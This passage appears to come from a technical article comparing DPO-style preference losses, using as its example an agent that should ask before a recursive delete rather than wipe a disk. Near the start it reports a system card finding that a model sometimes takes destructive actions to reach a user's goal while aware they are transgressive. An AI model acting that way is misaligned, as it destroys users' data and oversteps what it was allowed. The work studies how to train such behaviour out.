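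Rates this high are easy to compare before and after training. They don't measure how often the agent acts destructively in ordinary use, because the developer deliberately chose dangerous contexts. If an agent acts destructively in 20% of such contexts and encounters one in every 10 million calls, its overall rate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per call. Estimating how often these contexts occur requires data from real use.

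Tests of this kind can also show what an agent still has to learn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Training such a model on a preference pair that shows only that destroying data is wrong may add little. The model needs to learn to refrain from destructive actions even when they would help it finish the task.

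A developer who trains a model on tempting contexts should test it on different ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. The result did not come from DPO, but training on preference pairs could have the same effect. An agent trained on pairs about full disks should therefore also be tested on ambiguous database identifiers, misdirected cleanups and other hazards absent from its training data.

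## Changes to the loss and to the starting model

DPO gives the push on the chosen response and the push on the rejected response the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Most proposed repairs either make the two weights differ or make the pushes stop sooner. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compares losses by two numbers, the strength $d_w$ of the upward push and the strength $d_l$ of the downward one. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small update changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

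$$d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

In the disk-space pair, the chosen response loses log-probability when the cosine between the gradients exceeds $0.43\,d_w/d_l$. Under DPO the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1, so the threshold is 0.43. If a repair raises the ratio above about 2.3, the threshold exceeds 1, the largest possible cosine, so a small step can't lower the chosen response's log-probability.

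In the formulas below, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so the margin $m$ is $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$. Beta is 0.1 in all the worked examples.

### Stopping at a finite margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) because a preference that always has the same label drives DPO's margin towards infinity. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

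$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target margin is 5 nats. At the speeds estimated earlier for the disk-space pair, the delete command would fall from −60 to about −64, instead of to −110, and the chosen response would gain a little under 1 nat. The loss would then stop widening the pair's margin, and would narrow it again if training on other pairs pushed it past the target.

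IPO limits only the difference between the log-ratios. A chosen response that loses 5 nats while the command loses 10 also meets the target. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) closes this gap with a target for each response. As Mouiche and Bahi write it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m) + (\Delta_w - c)^2 + (\Delta_l + c)^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

The chosen response now has a target of −15 nats, up from −20, and the command has a target of −65 nats. The squared terms determine these targets almost entirely, since the logistic term moves them by only about 0.01 nats.

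A reduction of five nats is plenty for a command that the agent would never run, but it may be too small for the cleanup command with one wrong character in its path. That command's log-probability starts at −10 nats. Cal-DPO would lower it to −15, which would cut accidents from 45 per million such cleanups to about 0.3. Lowering beta to 0.025 would raise the target reduction to 20 nats, but it would do so for every pair in the dataset, including those about trivial errors such as misplaced commas.

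### Writing severity into the loss

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives each pair its own target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m - \delta)$$

where the offset $\delta$ grows with how much better the chosen response is. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it is an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores. With an offset of zero, the loss is ordinary DPO. In an experiment on summarization the scores were human ratings, and a developer of agents could use an estimate of damage instead. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) puts SimPO's target margin into the same formula, with a constant in place of the pair's own offset.

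This does the wrong thing on the disk-space pair, even though it looks like the missing term for severity. An offset of 5 shifts the saturation curve by $\delta/\beta$, or 50 nats. The gradient weight starts at $0.99\beta$ instead of $0.5\beta$, and is still $0.5\beta$ when the command's log-probability has fallen to −110. Labelling the call as a disaster makes training spend longer lowering a probability that was already low enough, and gives any side effects more time to build up.

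The same offset would be useful for the faulty cleanup, where each nat prevents real accidents. A better score would be expected harm (severity times probability), which would give the faulty cleanup a large offset and the recursive delete almost none.

SafeDPO is a cruder version of the idea. According to *BSO* (2026), it uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It swaps the preferred and rejected responses when only the preferred one is unsafe, then adds a fixed margin to every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the objective. The labels are also binary, so they cannot show that wiping a disk is worse than overwriting a settings file.

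The constrained method that Yang and colleagues propose in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* has a margin that depends on probability:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

They want a larger margin for pairs in which both responses are improbable, which they regard as hard. For the delete command, the second fraction is about $10^{26}$, so unless $\gamma$ is tiny, the pair's weight would stay at its maximum throughout training. Long ordinary answers also have very small probabilities, so the formula would need rescaling before anyone used it on whole responses. Even then, it would give extra weight to pairs that are far off-policy.

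### Protecting the chosen response

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m - \lambda\max(0,\,-\beta\Delta_w)\big)$$

Cho and colleagues object that this loss, like DPO's, can reach its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any probability above zero. With $\lambda$ at 5, a 5-nat fall in the chosen response's log-probability lowers the sigmoid's input by 3, and a further 30-nat fall in the delete command's log-probability would offset this. In their toy task, with four possible responses to each of four prompts, the rejected responses still dominated DPO-Positive's training.

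Their objection concerns where training could end, but the effect of a single small step is more favorable. Once the chosen response falls below its starting probability, the upward push on it becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the command. A ratio of 6 is well above 2.3, so the next small step would make the chosen response more likely again. DPO-Positive should therefore keep the response that asks first near its starting probability, but it doesn't help raise it further.

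A simpler remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The weight on the chosen response is then $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, a common setting, the first update pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 1.05 and the command down with a weight of 0.05. By a margin of 50 nats, the weight on the command has fallen below 0.001, and the update is almost entirely fine-tuning on the chosen response. Cho and colleagues warn that the added term can dominate and move the model far from the reference. When they plotted the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 was extreme.

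A much smaller $\alpha$ may be enough for the disk-space pair. Since $d_w/d_l$ has to exceed 2.3, an $\alpha$ of about 0.07 would prevent displacement at the first update, and smaller values would be enough as the pair saturates. This standard is weaker than the one Cho and colleagues apply, because it only keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. In safety training, an added likelihood term also prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw with ordinary DPO.

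### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - \log\frac{q\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-q)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With $q$ at 0.5, the second term cannot fall below $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, so the delete command can contribute at most 0.69 nats to the margin, however improbable it becomes. The gradient on the command's log-probability starts at 50% of the gradient on the chosen response's log-probability, and drops below 1% of it once the command's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats.

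The same bound limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the dataset has one pair and the loss falls at every step, the expression in square brackets can't go below zero, so the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-q$ of its starting probability. The loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1, which for the disk-space pair would mean that the agent always asks its question in exactly the same words.

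DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues' paper of that name, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l\big)$$

They prove that one step of their method changes the average log-probability of the chosen responses, relative to a DPO step, by an amount proportional to $1-f$ times the inner product of the two gradients. For similar responses that product is usually positive, so a smaller $f$ protects the chosen response better but reduces the margin. Setting $f$ too low worsens results. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f$ at 0.9 and 6.12 with $f$ at 0.5.

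When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the theorem implies that a factor above 1 would raise both the chosen response's probability and the margin. A clarifying question and a recursive delete might have opposing gradients. But the larger factor would mostly push down a command the model already almost never produces. In the only attempt, Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback with a factor of 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

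DPO-Shift applies one factor to the whole dataset. CW-DPO (cooling-weighted DPO), which Zhang and colleagues developed for models that describe images, calculates a factor for each pair from the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$:

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{T}\right)$$

The method is meant to ignore rejected responses that the model already finds very unlikely. By default, the floor is −3.0 and the temperature $T$ is 1.0. The delete command is very unlikely, but it still gets a factor of 0.82 because its 35 routine tokens offset the five destructive ones, raising the average log-probability per token to −60/40, or −1.5. A 40-token cleanup command with a total log-probability of −10 would get 0.94, so the method hardly distinguishes a real risk from a negligible one.

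In image captioning, CW-DPO beat DPO by 142.6 to 136.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Removing the special fine-tuning stage that precedes DPO lowered the score to 137.6, while fixing the cooling weight at a constant lowered it only to 141.5, although Zhang and colleagues credit the weight above all. They say the fine-tuning stage is meant to keep rejected responses from becoming too improbable, but its formula penalises them for being too probable, so it would not penalise the delete command at all.

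### Working the gate on the delete command

Gate-DPO, the method Mouiche and Bahi propose, has nearly the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_w - g\,\Delta_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

The gate $g$ changes with the policy during training, but the gradient treats it as a constant. The gate has two versions. In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.10. In the token-level version, $s$ is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005.

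The geometric mean of the delete command's token probabilities is $e^{-1.5}$, about 0.22. That is above 0.10, so the sequence-level gate is 0.998 and the first update is practically the same as in DPO. The gate drops to one half only when the command's log-probability has fallen to −92 nats.

The token-level gate does drop in this case. Five of the 40 tokens are rare, which is more than 10%, so $s$ is about 1 in 60,000 and the gate falls to its floor. At these settings, the floor is $\sigma(-50 \times 0.005)$, or about 0.44. The result depends on how many routine tokens the command contains. If the same five rare tokens were in a 60-token command, the 10% cutoff would fall on a routine token and the gate would open.

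The table compares the pushes at the first update.

| Loss and setting | Push on the chosen response divided by push on the command | Cosine above which the chosen response loses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO or Cal-DPO | 1 | 0.43 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | 1.002 | 0.43 |
| CW-DPO | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| Bounded-DPO, $q$ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | 2.3 | 0.99 |
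| DPO with added likelihood, $\alpha$ = 1 | 21 | None |

A gate also delays saturation, because it shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid. Once the command's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, DPO's weight is 0.0067 of beta. With the token-level gate it is about 0.10 of beta, so the agent keeps learning to list the files and ask. With the sequence-level gate, which has fallen to 0.14 by then, the weight is about 0.33 of beta.

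If a gate closed completely, the loss would become $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)$, which doesn't contain the rejected response. Training would then imitate the chosen response with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely. Bounded-DPO has nearly the same effect once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by a few nats. If ignoring the rejected response is best, a developer can fine-tune on the chosen response alone and doesn't need to write a rejected one, such as the delete command. A gate is more useful on a mixed dataset, where it can reduce the influence of rejected responses the model would almost never produce and leave the plausible ones alone.

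### A different measure of drift

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* goes back to the RLHF objective and replaces its Kullback–Leibler penalty. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Many penalties for drift have the form of an average of $\phi(t)$ over the reference model's responses, and each gives a loss like DPO's:

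$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi'(t_w) - \beta\,\phi'(t_l)\big)$$

Pipano and colleagues derive two conditions on $\phi$. Its slope must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, so that the reward can be eliminated as in DPO's derivation, and its minimum must lie at $t = 1$ or above. The second condition matters because the loss contains only responses from the dataset, so it is equally consistent with an objective that penalises drift on those responses alone. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, that objective pushes $t$ for the dataset's responses down to the minimum of $\phi$ or below. For the Kullback–Leibler penalty, $\phi(t) = t\log t$ has its minimum at $1/e$, so even chosen responses then lose almost two thirds of their probability.

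The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $\phi(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1. Its slope is $(\log t)/t$, which acts like a beta that grows as a response becomes less likely. The disk-space pair would therefore saturate very quickly. Once the delete command's log-probability has fallen by 2.9 nats, the loss is as low as DPO's at a margin of 50, so the log-probability would stop falling near −63.

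The formula has a drawback for the chosen response that the paper does not discuss. The slope $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$ and then declines, so once a chosen response has gained 1 nat, the loss penalizes any further gain. The question in the disk-space pair would stay at about −19, and an agent that seldom asks questions would learn little from the pair.

The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and measured its win rate against the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided this decline but barely improved on the starting model. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling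 in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The second condition is only necessary, so meeting it does not guarantee that displacement stops.

### The repairs side by side

Mouiche and Bahi compared ordinary DPO with several of these losses, using Pythia-410M and the same Anthropic-HH pairs for each. The table gives average changes in log-probability, in nats.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
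|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Most of the improvement comes from stopping early. IPO and Cal-DPO remove nearly all the damage without a gate. Gate-DPO's lead over Cal-DPO on chosen responses is less than 0.3 nats, which is too small to show which method is better when the paper's two figures for ordinary DPO differ by about 7 nats.

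DPO-Shift did better in its developers' experiments than in Mouiche and Bahi's. Llama 3 8B's average log-probability on chosen test responses was about −1.5 nats per token after DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95, against −2.9 after DPO. The two tests used different models and datasets, and Mouiche and Bahi made five passes through the data rather than one.

Gate-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. In one LLaMA-7B run, however, the log-probability of the rejected responses also rose, by 2.17 nats. When the gate is low, the upward push on a similar chosen response can outweigh the remaining downward push on the rejected one. A rise of 2.17 nats makes a response almost nine times as likely, which is harmless for a recursive delete with a log-probability of −60 but would be serious for a faulty cleanup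 at −10.

The evidence on response quality is limited. On 30 UltraFeedback prompts, judge models chose whichever of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. With so few prompts, the uncertainty is about 18 percentage points either way, and answers from both kinds of model often broke down into repeated phrases. Mouiche and Bahi ran no safety benchmark and leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust the relative strength of the two pushes using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They report safer models with competitive general ability, but they studied harmful text, not tool calls.

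### Teaching the rejected response first

Ren and Sutherland keep the DPO loss and change the starting model. Squeezing is worst when training lowers the probability of a response that is already improbable, so their "extend" method fine-tunes the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO. The rejected response is then fairly likely when DPO starts, so lowering its probability concentrates less probability elsewhere.

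They compared the result with a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on chosen responses before the same DPO.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended model is slightly worse than the other model, as expected after training on inferior answers. After DPO it is better, although the two judges disagree on how much better.

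In Mouiche and Bahi's replication, the chosen responses still lost 12.20 nats, slightly more than under DPO alone. The replication did reproduce another of Ren and Sutherland's findings, a smaller decline in other text (20.27 nats instead of 27.55). The reported changes in chosen and rejected responses imply a margin of 11.06, but the paper gives 8.86.

Ren and Sutherland justify the method by noting that both responses in a typical pair are reasonable answers. This doesn't hold for the disk-space pair, where the first stage would teach the agent to wipe the data directory. If fine-tuning raised the probability of each of the command's five rare tokens to 0.1, the command's log-probability would rise from −60 nats to about −16.5, which is a change in probability from 1 in $10^{26}$ to 1 in 15 million.

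DPO would then lower the command's probability again in the contexts that the pairs cover. But fine-tuning also raises that probability in other contexts, such as a full disk after several failed cleanups, and DPO may not reverse the increase in all of them. A developer who uses "extend" should leave catastrophic calls out of the fine-tuning data. Pairs built from an agent's own mistakes, as in *SafeBranch*, don't need this fine-tuning, because their rejected actions are already likely.

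### What changing the loss cannot supply

A finite target or a bound stops training from continuing to lower the probability of a command that is already negligible. Protecting the chosen response keeps the agent from asking less often. Weakening the rejected term reduces the decline in unrelated text and lets the model keep learning from the chosen response. For a dataset that already contains catastrophic pairs, adding a likelihood term is the simplest precaution.

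But if a developer replaced the delete command with random letters whose tokens had the same probabilities, every loss in this section would have the same value and give each push the same weight, apart from any offset or safety label added by hand. Even the offset would reflect only how bad the call is, not that the fault is an unchecked path or that a cleanup command with one wrong character has the same fault. As in ordinary DPO, the agent would have to learn that through shared parameters. Filtering by CHES score doesn't teach it either, since filtering only removes pairs. A developer who wants the agent to learn about faulty cleanups has to include them in the data.
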